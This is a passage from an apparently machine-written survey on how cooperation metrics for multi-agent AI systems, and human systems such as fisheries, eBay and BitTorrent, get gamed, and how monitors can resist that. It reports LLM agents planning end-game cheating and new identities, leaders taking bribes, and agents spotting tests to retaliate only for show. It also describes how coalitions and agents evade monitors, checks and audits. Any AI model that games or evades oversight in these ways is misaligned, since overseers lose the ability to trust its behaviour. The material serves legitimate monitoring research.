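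None of these mechanisms deals with unreported violations. An agent that never reports anything keeps a reliability of 2/3 forever. Under escalating penalties, an agent that files one mistaken report drops to 1/3 and needs six confirmed reports to recover. If a monitor rewarded agents for high reliability, their safest policy would be to report nothing. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose paying agents to watch one another, funded by fees for using the system. They don't rely on fines because an agent may be able to leave and return under a new identity. A new identity would also restore a false accuser's reliability to 2/3.

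Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the checker itself. Their mathematical analysis also leaves out accusers who work together or adapt their behaviour to their current score.

### Ratings from other agents

Another weakness of a reputation score is that it describes past conduct. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought from and rated other GPT-4o agents. A seller earned 4 by selling a good product honestly and 6 by passing off a poor one as good. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and their ratings became visible after a delay.

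When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In about 63% of the answers, the seller also intended to return under a new identity. These are stated plans rather than actions, and the model is old. Still, a seller that carried out such a plan would have its best rating just before it started cheating.

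Sellers in this market cheated less when they could back their claims with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect. The average number of counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) similarly reports that AI merchants made up product claims freely when lying carried no penalty, and much less once it reduced their sales.

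### Paying the enforcer

If one agent decides the sanctions, the others can try to influence it. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied this in 4,320 five-player games of 15 rounds each. Every player receives 10 points per round, and each point contributed to the pool returns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player. At 0.5, the game is the running example with a leader added. One of the five players is the leader for the whole game and can fine the others. Fined points leave the game.

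In some of the games, members could also offer the leader payments, each with a private note. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender. Every player had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal, some were also responsible for the group's total earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

The table shows the average fines that leaders running on GPT-5.6-Luna imposed on members who contributed nothing.

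| Leader's goal | Free riders who offered no payment | Free riders who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If each contributed point returns 0.5 points to the contributor, a member that gives nothing instead of 10 gains 5 points. A fine of 7.7 exceeds that gain, but a fine of 1.8 leaves the member 3.2 points ahead. If it can pay less than 3.2 points to get the smaller fine, it does better by free riding than by contributing everything and avoiding fines.

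The fines are averages over all three returns, and members chose whether to pay, so part of the gap may reflect differences between games. But leaders in these games were also more lenient towards members who offered payments at all other contribution levels. Members seemed to learn from this. Free riders who had offered a payment and escaped a fine did the same in the next round 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the leader's goal. When a leader refused a payment, the member contributed an average of 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round. Allowing payments lowered the group's total earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%.

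Elections may not keep such a leader in check. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents elect a manager every five rounds, with power to punish and reward the others. The six models in the study are older than those in Baltaji and Varshney's. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. The managers kept winning because the opposition split its votes among several candidates, so the record is not evidence of approval. When the manager's job came with a salary, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began to do so.

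### Fewer fines without more compliance

Publishing what leaders and members do is a common remedy for corruption. Baltaji and Varshney ran every game with and without disclosure. Under disclosure, every player could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's answers and the fines. The table shows how disclosure changed the results for GPT-5.6-Luna groups where payments were possible. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes, but the paper reports no significance test for payments.

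| Leader's goal | Total fines | Payments offered to leader | Members' contributions | Group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | −64.2%* | Quadrupled | −22.0%* | −7.3%* |
| Own and group earnings | −30.7%* | Tripled | −13.5% | −1.5% |
| Group earnings first | −19.6%* | Tripled | −10.6% | −2.0% |

Fines fell in all three cases, so discipline improved by that measure. But members did not contribute more in any of them, and they offered leaders far more money. The fall in contributions was statistically significant only where leaders cared about their own earnings, from 6.28 to 4.90 points per round. The other two falls, from 4.64 to 4.02 and from 5.25 to 4.69, could be due to chance. For those two groups, the evidence shows that fines can fall without any gain in compliance, but not that compliance got worse.

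Total earnings in the same two sets of groups stayed almost unchanged. Their leaders contributed three times as much in one set and about a tenth more in the other, so heavy contributors again helped to hide what the rest were doing. The drop in fines also helped to keep the total up, because points that a leader doesn't take as fines stay in the game. Judged by total earnings and fines together, the groups would have looked stable and less in need of policing.

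Fines can also rise while cooperation falls. When GPT-5.6-Luna groups with self-interested leaders were able to make payments without disclosure, fines rose by 28% and members' contributions fell by 16.5%. Total fines depend on both the number of offences and the leader's willingness to punish them. The average fine for members who contributed nothing separates these two factors, and in these games it also showed that leaders were lenient towards members who paid.

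### A free rider in full view

In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members hardly ever offered payments, and leaders with some responsibility for the group tended to impose heavier fines on those who did. Yet with self-interested leaders, merely allowing payments lowered the group's earnings by 11.5%. Members contributed less and leaders imposed more fines, including on members who had offered nothing. These fines cost the group more than they achieved, even though the leaders weren't corrupt.

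Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. The table compares these games with and without disclosure. Asterisks again mark statistically significant changes.

| Model | Leader's goal | Members' contributions | Group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Own earnings | −49.8%* | −15.2%* |
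| GPT-5.6-Luna | Own and group earnings | −55.9%* | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Group earnings first | −15.9% | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | −17.2%* | −4.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | +5.9% | −6.1%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group earnings first | −38.4%* | −8.6%* |

In the GPT-5.6-Luna groups, disclosure let everyone see an agent contribute nothing and offer the leader one point each round. The other members' offers to leaders rose at least ninefold. Claude Haiku 5.5 members didn't start paying leaders, but they contributed less under two of the three instructions. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider was enough to discourage them, even when the leader punished it. Since players saw contributions, payments and fines at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

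### When disclosure helped

Disclosure had a clear benefit in one set of Baltaji and Varshney's games. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups with no scripted free rider, whose leaders put the group first, members' contributions rose by 44% and total earnings by 9%. Both gains were statistically significant and didn't require leaders to contribute more. But members' contributions started low, at only 1.9 of their 10 points. In GPT-5.6-Luna groups where payments were impossible, members also contributed slightly more with disclosure under all three instructions, although the paper reports no significance test for these differences.

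Seyedin and colleagues found that agents were generally more honest when punishment was visible. They counted a promise as broken when an agent contributed much less than it had promised. When everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none of their promises. When the manager punished anonymously, these models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%, respectively. Qwen Plus broke about 21% in both conditions. With only five trials per condition and no estimate of the variation between them, the small differences are weak evidence.

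The effect of disclosure also depends on what people see. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 71 studies of public goods games with human players. After adjusting for differences such as group size and the return on contributions, they found that people gave about 6 percentage points more of their endowment when they could see each member's contribution, but about 12 points less when they could see each member's earnings. The drop may occur because people copy the highest earner, who in a public goods game is usually a free rider.

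Baltaji and Varshney adapted their game from an earlier experiment with 274 people in Canada. In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) reports that the option of bribing the leader reduced contributions by 25%. Full disclosure recovered part of the loss when leaders had strong powers to punish or when contributions earned a high return. With weak leaders and low returns, full disclosure had no effect, and revealing only the leaders' contributions made matters worse. Muthukrishna argues that paying the leader is a member's best option in those conditions, so disclosure mainly teaches people how much to pay. Baltaji and Varshney also varied the leader's power and the return, but they averaged over both when measuring disclosure's effects, so their figures don't show whether AI agents respond to disclosure under the same conditions as people.

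## Have human systems been misjudged by their own cooperation metrics?

People have used a few summary numbers to manage fisheries, marketplaces and file-sharing networks for decades, and some of those numbers have been badly wrong. Chinese officials inflated catch figures, eBay traders discouraged complaints by retaliating against them, and programmers wrote software that exploited BitTorrent's reciprocity rule. The number used in the cod fishery off Newfoundland went wrong mostly without anyone trying to distort it.

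### Catch rates and the northern cod

Fisheries scientists often judge a stock by catch per unit of effort, such as tons of fish per hour of trawling. The figure works well if it is proportional to the number of fish, but often it isn't, because crews go where the fish are. Suppose a stock lives in 100 equally dense shoals and a boat can always find one within an hour. Crews will catch as much per hour when 20 shoals remain as they did at the start, an effect scientists call hyperstability.

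They usually describe it with a power curve,

catch rate = q × N^β,

where N is the size of the stock and q is a constant. If β is 1, the two fall together. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock.

| β | Catch rate when half the stock is left | Catch rate when a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% |

Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with research surveys of the same stocks. For the three groups of fish they examined, the average β was between 0.64 and 0.75, so catch rates typically understate a decline without hiding it completely. This hyperstability can be worse where fish gather to spawn, and *The illusion of plenty* documents two such recreational fisheries where it masked a collapse. Catch rates can also exaggerate a decline. *A Meta-Analysis of Nonlinearity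 in the Relationship Between CPUE and Abundance* covers four fisheries for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, and concludes that catch rates there were more likely to fall faster than the stock. Because the error varies in both size and direction, a monitor can't simply apply a standard correction.

The best-known case is the northern cod, whose collapse led Canada to close the fishery in 1992. Government scientists had estimated the stock from the ages of the fish that boats landed, then calibrated the result against trawlers' catch rates, research surveys or both. Hutchings and Myers (1994) blamed reliance on catch rates for much of the overfishing. Estimates calibrated against catch rates suggested that the stock had tripled between 1978 and 1988, while those calibrated against surveys suggested little change.

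Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, reviewed the assessments year by year and disputed this account. They worked for the government department that had produced the assessments, so they had a stake in the answer, but some of their points are hard to dismiss. Later estimates show that the stock did grow by about 60% between 1980 and 1985. Catch rates tracked this growth reasonably well until 1984, then began to overestimate the stock. The serious failure came between 1988 and 1990, when catch rates rose while the stock was shrinking. Either the boats had become more effective or the remaining cod had crowded into a small area where trawlers could still fill their nets.

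Hutchings and Myers had fitted a power curve, with a β of 0.4 to 0.5, to the relationship between catch rate and stock size. Murphy and Shelton found no sign of that curve and saw a roughly proportional relationship that broke down near the end. The difference matters for reconstructing what went wrong, but less for someone monitoring the stock at the time, who would have seen good catch rates from a declining stock either way.

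The surveys misled people too. An abnormally high survey result in 1986 inflated the next year's stock estimate, while the catch rate correctly showed little change. Surveys around 1990 found two large generations of young cod, but these had disappeared from later surveys by the age of five or six. Shelton (2005) re-estimated the stock from surveys alone in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* and concluded that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years. But he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock was a significant factor in the collapse.

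The error came to light slowly. In 1986 an internal working paper argued that scientists had been overestimating the stock since the late 1970s, but its corrected index showed a decline from 1983 to 1985, when the stock was probably growing. Scientists lowered their estimates in September 1988 and again in January 1989 as new data came in, but they kept using catch rates until May 1992.

None of this required gaming, since skippers produced a high catch rate just by trying to catch fish. Murphy and Shelton read Hutchings and Myers as implying that government scientists had adjusted their interpretation to fit official predictions of growth, but reported that their own review didn't support this.

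### China's growing catch

China's official catch rates also stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 1995, which is suspicious because fishing effort had grown two- to fivefold. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, considered hyperstability as an explanation and rejected it because catch rates had fallen steeply between the 1960s and the 1980s. That argument is weak on its own, since hyperstability could have set in later. Records from individual boats are more convincing. Staff of a regional fisheries authority found that the annual catch of monitored trawlers from the city of Dongguan dropped from 792 kg per kilowatt of engine power in 1986 to 369 kg in 1998. Official figures for the South China Sea implied a rise over roughly the same period, from 690 kg per kilowatt in 1981 to 1,060 kg in the late 1990s. The real catch rate was falling, so the reported catch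 must have been too high. The staff estimated the over-reporting at 30% to 40%.

Local officials had a clear motive to inflate the figures, because their promotions depended on growth in output, and they reported that output themselves. Watson and colleagues think small upward adjustments by many officials would have been enough, without anyone in Beijing inventing the totals, since each level of government passed its figures to the next. If townships, counties, cities and provinces each add 5%, the national figure ends up 22% too high. The reported marine catch almost doubled, from 7.7 million tons in 1993 to 15.0 million in 1998.

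Watson and Pauly then tested the reported figures against a model. They divided the ocean into 176,000 cells and estimated how catches depended on conditions such as depth, temperature and plant growth, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. The model's predictions were reasonable for most of the world but far below the reported catch near China. For 1999, it predicted 5.5 million tons from the waters that China manages, compared with 10.1 million reported, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. The correction reversed the world trend. The Independent reported that global catches had fallen by 360 million kg a year in the 1990s, whereas official statistics had shown a rise of 315 million kg a year.

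A Chinese official replied that fishing was too small a part of the economy for anyone to have a reason to exaggerate. Associated Press (2001) pointed out that a spokesman for the same ministry had said a month earlier that local officials used to earn promotions for increases in the catch. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world figures from what governments submit. FAO acknowledged that it had tried for more than six years to get China to address the over-reporting, which China had strongly denied. FAO later accepted in its world fisheries review that China's statistics might be too high.

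It is less certain how much China exaggerated its catch than that it did so. Watson and Pauly's model assumes that Chinese waters yield about as much as similar waters elsewhere, but a heavily fished sea can yield more weight if boats switch to smaller species lower in the food chain. Each step down the chain produces about ten times as much living matter, so a fall of 0.2 in the catch's average level could explain a catch 58% larger. Watson and colleagues checked for this and found that China's reported catch had grown by more than the shift could explain. However, they used a worldwide average for the tenfold figure, so their check is better evidence of over-reporting than of any particular amount.

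In response to the over-reporting, the Chinese government announced a "zero growth" policy that barred landings from rising above their 1998 level. The reported catch went from 14.97 million tons in 1998 to 14.98 million in 1999 and 14.78 million in 2000. Watson and colleagues find these flat figures no more believable than the earlier growth. The policy removed the incentive to exaggerate more each year, but officials who reported a sudden drop to the true level would still have had to explain it.

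### eBay's positive ratings

On eBay, traders kept ratings high by withholding complaints. Until 2008, the buyer and seller in each sale could publicly rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. A buyer who complained about a late or faulty item risked a negative rating in return, which would make other sellers wary, so it was safer to keep quiet.

The table shows the share of ratings that would be positive if every satisfied buyer left a positive rating, but only some dissatisfied buyers left a negative one and the rest left none.

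| Sales that go badly | All unhappy buyers complain | A quarter complain | A tenth complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 40 in 100 | 60% | 86% | 94% |

If a tenth of dissatisfied buyers complain, doubling a seller's bad sales lowers the seller's score by only four points. If the worst sellers are also the quickest to retaliate against complaints, they may score higher than honest sellers.

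Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, concluded that reciprocity in feedback distorts the information a market needs and hampers trust and trade. They started from patterns in the ratings on eBay and other platforms, then ran laboratory markets with different feedback rules. The laboratory helped because eBay's records show who rated whom but not whether a buyer who left no rating was satisfied. In the experiments, changing how feedback flowed between traders produced more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade.

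In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Buyers could now complain without fear of a bad rating, but their scores became nearly meaningless because sellers could only praise them or stay silent.

A seller who retaliates to deter complaints is gaming the rating, because this raises the score without improving the service. But buyers who were only protecting themselves withheld most of the missing information. Punishing people who behave badly usually supports cooperation, but traders on eBay punished people who had reported bad behaviour, which helped to conceal it.

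### Exploiting BitTorrent

BitTorrent users who want the same large file form a "swarm" and exchange pieces of it. Each user's program, or client, sends data mainly to the few partners that have recently sent it data fastest. It also occasionally sends data to a randomly chosen user, so that newcomers with nothing to offer can get started. The rule resembles tit-for-tat, with a partner's recent upload speed as the measure of cooperation.

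Because the rule ranks partners, a user gains nothing by sending more than is needed to stay among a partner's favourites. BitTyrant, a modified client that researchers built in 2007, exploited this. Suppose a client uploads 100 kB per second, giving 25 to each of four partners, and each sends back 20, for a total of 80. If 15 is enough to remain a favourite, the client can serve six partners instead, giving 90 and receiving 120. All six rank it as a good cooperator, although it uploads less in total than before.

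In tests on real swarms, a BitTyrant client with an upload capacity of 1 Mbit per second downloaded a median of 70% faster. Users at every capacity could gain while uploading less. Their partners could lose, because ordinary swarms had depended on fast users giving away more than the rule required. If every user adopted the selfish strategy, average performance could fall below that of ordinary BitTorrent. In the original tests, an individual appeared to gain by using BitTyrant whether or not others did, but in later experiments the advantage disappeared once BitTyrant was widespread.

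*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) presented BitThief, a cruder client that never uploaded real data but could still download entire files at high speed. It worked even when nobody in the swarm was sharing a complete copy. BitThief used the capacity that clients give out regardless of a partner's score. It didn't game the score itself, since any partner that kept one would have given it zero. The paper also found that sharing communities, which are meant to promote cooperation, gave their members many incentives to cheat.

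How much free riders harmed other users is harder to establish. Locher and colleagues' private test swarm had only four downloaders and one user with the full file. Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found in experiments on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, that free riding could seriously degrade performance. Yet BitTorrent remained very successful, and someone who checked only whether downloads finished would have had little reason to suspect the rule. Researchers exposed its weakness by building clients to attack it.

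### Activity and votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. By February it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). That count is a poor measure of how many agents were taking part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the site couldn't verify that an account was autonomous or stop scripts from registering accounts in bulk, and that a significant share of accounts were inactive or not autonomous. After a few weeks of rapid growth, weekly activity began a slow decline.

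Counts of posts and comments were also inflated. At one stage, four accounts, often commenting within a second of one another, wrote 32% of all comments, inflating the total by almost half. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found one identical command for creating cryptocurrency tokens posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Counting posts, or even separate accounts, would have made this look like widespread interest. *MoltGraph* (2026) shows that a small number of very active agents shaped much of even the genuine-looking discussion.

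Votes could have helped separate useful posts from spam, but agents rarely used them to criticise. In the data *Form Without Function* (2026) analyses, downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10% to 20% on Reddit, and 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments received no upvotes. *Agents in the Wild* found that cryptocurrency posts got lower scores, so votes carried some information, though not enough to stop the campaigns. Downvotes were scarce, much as complaints were on eBay, but there is no evidence that fear of retaliation was the cause. The agents may have been disposed to agree, or have had no reason to vote.

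These studies show that activity counts on a live agent platform can be badly inflated. They are weaker evidence that AI agents game metrics, because human operators may have been behind the campaigns. Moltbook also has no common task or shared resource, so nobody can calculate how far the inflated counts misrepresented welfare.

### What real cases can show that simulations can't

In a simulation, researchers usually choose the metric and often script the gaming, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where clients discarded images on instruction. Chinese officials exploited the reporting system for years without being told to, despite a law against it. Real cases can also show what happens after someone questions the figures. FAO suspected the Chinese figures for years but kept publishing them because it depended on the government that supplied them. Simulations rarely include this pressure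 to stay on good terms with the agents being monitored.

The main weakness of real cases is that the truth is unknown. Nobody knows how many tons of fish Chinese boats landed in 1999, and scientists were still arguing about the causes of the cod collapse 13 years after the fishery closed. A simulation records the true stock at every step, and researchers can rerun it with the same agents and a different metric. Bolton and colleagues needed laboratory markets for this reason, even though they had eBay's own data. The BitTorrent tests had some of the advantages of both real cases and simulations, since researchers could put a modified client into swarms of real users and measure what it gained.

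Famous failures are also a poor guide to how often metrics fail, because people don't investigate metrics that have worked for decades or failures they haven't noticed yet. Harley, Myers and Dunn avoided much of this problem by collecting hundreds of catch-rate series and comparing each with a survey, whether or not the stock had collapsed. Nobody seems to have done the same for ratings, complaint counts or any of the metrics researchers now use on AI agents.

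## How can a monitor make its readings harder to game?

If two groups produce identical readings, no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a short lemma. Any rule gets the same input for both groups, so it must return the same verdict. In the running example, the reciprocators and the unconditional contributors produce identical readings as long as nobody defects. A monitor therefore has to obtain readings that differ between such groups, or give agents less reason to fake the readings it already has.

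### Planting a defection

In a perturbation test, the monitor makes one agent defect, then records which of the others stop cooperating and when they resume. GovSim is an early example with language models, in which Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch before a greedy newcomer joined. The newcomer was also a language model, and the others could persuade it to take less, so the test was harder for some groups than for others. A scripted defector puts every group through the same test. The monitor also needs a record of ordinary rounds for comparison, since agents sometimes stop contributing for unrelated reasons.

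In the earlier example of agents that meet in random pairs, defecting pays once fewer than 37% of them are reciprocators. Suppose the true share is 50%, and the monitor wants to show that it is above 37%. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a group that is exactly at the threshold, and it wants an 80% chance of passing this one. If x₀ is 0.37 and x₁ is 0.5, the number of independent tests it needs is

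[(1.645 × √(x₀(1 − x₀)) + 0.842 × √(x₁(1 − x₁))) / (x₁ − x₀)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. The result is about 88, and the group passes if agents retaliate in at least 41 of them.

| True share of reciprocators | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 28 |
| 50% | about 88 |
| 45% | about 230 |
| 40% | about 1,600 |

Tests can confirm with fairly little effort that a healthy group is healthy, but they provide little information about a group close to the threshold, where information would be most useful.

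In the running example, each planted defection produces four responses, so 22 defections would be enough if the agents responded independently. Agents that watch one another or run on the same model probably don't. If the correlation between their responses is ρ, the monitor needs 1 + 3ρ times as many defections, or 55 when ρ is 0.5.

The tests also harm the group. If the agents stop contributing for one round after a defection, each test lowers the group's payoff by 15 in the first round and 75 in the next. Twenty-two tests lower it by 1,980, nearly as much as the group earns in 16 rounds of full cooperation. If the agents follow grim trigger, the first test ends contributions permanently. Planted defectors can also destroy a shared resource, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues found. With AI agents, a monitor can avoid this harm by testing copies in a separate environment, provided the copies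 can't tell they are in a separate environment.

Agents that recognise a test can retaliate for show. If the true share of reciprocators is x and the other agents recognise a fraction r of the tests, the monitor will measure

x + (1 − x)r.

A group with only 30% reciprocators would appear to be at the 37% threshold if the others recognised one test in ten, and to have 51% if they recognised three in ten. Running more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise.

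A monitor's best protection is to make the defections it plants look like the accidental ones that occur anyway. An agent can then score well only by responding to real defections too. Varying the wording of the instructions and game history also helps. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets out an audit of this kind for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The audit varies how the instructions describe the agent, whether they frame the game in terms of morality or risk, and whether the agent sees past rounds as a table or a story, with 30 runs per condition. If an agent punishes a permanent defector under one wording and tolerates it under another, a test with a single wording can't establish whether the agent is a reciprocator.

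### Reading the reasons as well as the moves

A monitor does less damage by observing how agents decide than by provoking them. M3-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, tested 11 language models and 50 people in 24 games, with and without messages, and scored their moves, the reasons they gave and their messages. Fixed rules turn the moves into a behaviour score, while Claude Opus 4.5 rates the reasons and messages. The table shows results for Kimi-K2-Thinking in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players knew that round 10 was the last. All scores run from 0 to 100.

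| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Self-interest in stated reasons | Strength of commitments in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 94 | 22 |

The behaviour score gave no warning before the final defection, but the other two scores had already changed a lot. Xie and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often an agent's reasons drift in the same way without a defection. A monitor would need that figure to decide when to raise an alarm.

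The benchmark also measures how far the three scores diverge, on the theory that a mismatch can expose opportunism. This is a rough guide, because an openly selfish agent could be perfectly consistent and a mismatch can have other causes. GPT-5 pro, for example, scored 92 for reasoning and 60 for communication in a simplified poker game, which the paper attributes to poor communication rather than deceit. In the paper's averages for the most complex games, Claude Opus 4.5's three scores lie within about 2 points of one another and people's within about 7, although the paper describes people as markedly more consistent than the models, especially in those games.

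The judge's scores agreed strongly with those of three human experts on 200 episodes, but scoring the process takes a lot of work because the judge rates every record five times. A more serious weakness is that agents may learn to write public-spirited reasons without changing their moves if training rewards those reasons. Xie and colleagues recommend treating signs of deception as warnings before deployment, and not as something to optimise.

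### Asking for evidence of finished work

iCORE, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, checks claims about work instead of motives. It keeps three linked records: what the agents did, what work they still owe and who is responsible for it, and the evidence that connects the two. An agent can't discharge an obligation just by announcing that the work is done. The claim needs a recorded action and a certificate that passes a check the operator specified in advance.

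iCORE's score is the average of two shares: the share of obligations whose claims have valid support, and the share for which no other available agent would be clearly better suited. Agents could raise such a score by deleting hard obligations. If 7 of 10 obligations have support, removing the other three would raise the first share from 70% to 100%. iCORE prevents this by freezing the list of affected obligations before any repair. An obligation that disappears without a valid reason counts as unsupported, so the first share stays at 70%.

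Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE on small structured tasks with injected faults, such as missing evidence or work assigned to the wrong agent. When iCORE could propose repairs, the agents got 79% of the required work right, compared with 64% when it only observed. With a language model choosing the actions, the figures were 67% and 36%. That model had only half a billion parameters and picked from a list of possible actions, so the result is weak evidence about agents doing open-ended work.

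The score's reliability depends heavily on the operator's check. When the researchers altered the check so that it accepted wrong results 65% of the time, the score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, while the share of work done correctly fell from 100% to 70%. When they shuffled the abilities that the system attributed to each agent, the score rose to 0.825, although the share of work done correctly fell to 83%.

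An agent that wanted to game iCORE would therefore target the check, much as the cheating programmers in Vaid's experiments wrote code for the visible tests. The design has no particular defence against this because it assumes that agents are fully cooperative and don't act strategically. iCORE also made runs with the language model 17% longer, and someone has to define the obligations and checks beforehand.

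### Comparing the group with the best it could do

A coalition can divert a group's effort while each member does plausible work. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for coalitions by measuring regret, the gap between the best attainable joint result and the actual one. In the running example, a lone defector reduces the group's earnings from 125 to 110, a regret of 15.

The monitor can calculate the optimum when it knows the value of every outcome and the agents have few enough options. Six agents that each choose one of eight tasks, or none, have 9⁶ (531,441) possible combinations, which a computer can search easily. Twenty agents with twenty tasks have about 3 × 10²⁶, too many to check one by one. Sometimes the rules give the optimum directly, as with the 600 tons a year that GovSim's lake can supply. When neither method works, as in most real projects, Nakamura and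 colleagues use a run without collusion as the reference. If that run went badly for other reasons, the measured regret will be too small.

Overall regret can miss a coalition that avoids doing obvious damage. In a simulated hospital, some coalitions were told to benefit their own members without visibly harming the whole. When a coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, overall regret stayed about the same as in groups with no coalition, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore also compare individual regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned if it alone had changed its choice. Their measure, "coalition advantage", is the average regret of non-members minus that of members. In the hospital, members usually had lower average regret than non-members.

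A coalition could still defeat a regret-based metric by acting first. Suppose its members claim all the best tasks, and claiming a task that someone else holds brings a heavy penalty. The other agents' best option is then to take what is left, so their regret is zero, the same as the members'. If the agents are equally skilled, overall regret is zero too.

The method also requires knowing which agents are in the coalition. Otherwise, a monitor could check every pair, but six agents form 15 pairs. With a 5% false-alarm rate per pair, an innocent group of six would trigger 0.75 false alarms on average.

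Nakamura and colleagues also ran a kind of perturbation test, in which they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it. Across 19 models, a language-model judge's collusion rating rose by a statistically significant average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel had no detectable effect on what the agents gained. The paper reports a positive change in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show one by chance. The agents seem to have talked more like colluders without acting that way. The test also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. The researchers didn't measure whether models recognised the evaluation, although they made the scenarios realistic and interactive partly to reduce that risk.

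### Keeping a reading away from the reward

A monitor can remove the motive for gaming a reading by not using it to pay, train or select agents. But the agents then have no incentive to work on improving it either. In the federated learning experiments, giving more weight to a hidden test brought the score closer to true welfare, but welfare also fell.

The separation is easy to lose. If a developer trains twenty versions of a team and deploys the one with the best hidden score, they are selecting for whatever raises it, even though no agent knows the score exists. Using the score to decide where to investigate is safer, as long as the consequences depend on what the investigation finds.

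### Random audits

Suppose gaming gains an agent g, the monitor audits it with probability a, an audit detects gaming with probability d, and detection costs the agent a penalty F. Gaming then has an expected payoff of g − adF, compared with zero for honesty, so it doesn't pay if

adF > g.

Audits deter free riding only if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. A free rider in the running example gains 5 per round, so if the monitor audits each agent in one round out of ten and always detects free riding when it audits, the penalty has to exceed 50. But a lone free rider earns only 30 in a round. If the monitor can't take more than the agent earned in that round, it has to audit each agent in more than one round in six.

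Audits can also make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise honest agents with probability f, honesty has an expected cost of afF, and the condition becomes

a(d − f)F > g.

If a monitor audits one round in ten, and its audits have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed 71 to deter gaming. Honest agents then lose about 0.7 per round to mistaken penalties, which may drive some of them away.

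The monitor also has to keep auditing when everyone behaves. M3-Bench includes an inspection game in which a violation gains 4, the fine is 6 and an inspection costs the inspector 1. Violating loses on average once the chance of inspection exceeds two-thirds. But the inspector earns only from fines, so it loses 1 whenever it inspects a compliant agent and would rather stop. In equilibrium, it inspects two-thirds of the time and the other player still violates one-sixth of the time. A monitor that commits to an audit rate above two-thirds would deter more violations, although it would collect no fines.

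Agents may try to predict audits, hide what auditors look for or pay the auditor, as members paid their leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's games. The monitor can use reports from other agents, weighted by each reporter's reliability, to direct some audits to likely offenders. It should choose the rest at random, because an offence that benefits everyone present may go unreported. It is also unclear how closely language models' decisions to cheat follow the expected gain and penalty, since most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even after seeing that an audit had penalised the cheater.

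### When several metrics help

Adding a second metric helps if falsely raising the first lowers the second. In the earlier example, an agent divides ten units of effort between visible contributions and hidden upkeep, and welfare is the product of the two. If the monitor starts measuring upkeep accurately, every unit the agent moves from upkeep to contributions lowers the upkeep reading.

The monitor still has to choose how to combine the two readings. Their sum is 10 however the agent divides its effort, so rewarding the sum gives the agent no reason to prefer one split over another. Rewarding the lower reading works better, because it is highest when both readings are 5, which is also where welfare peaks, at 25. But if the monitor measures upkeep by counting entries in a maintenance log, and the agent can write entries without doing the work, both readings can be high while welfare is zero.

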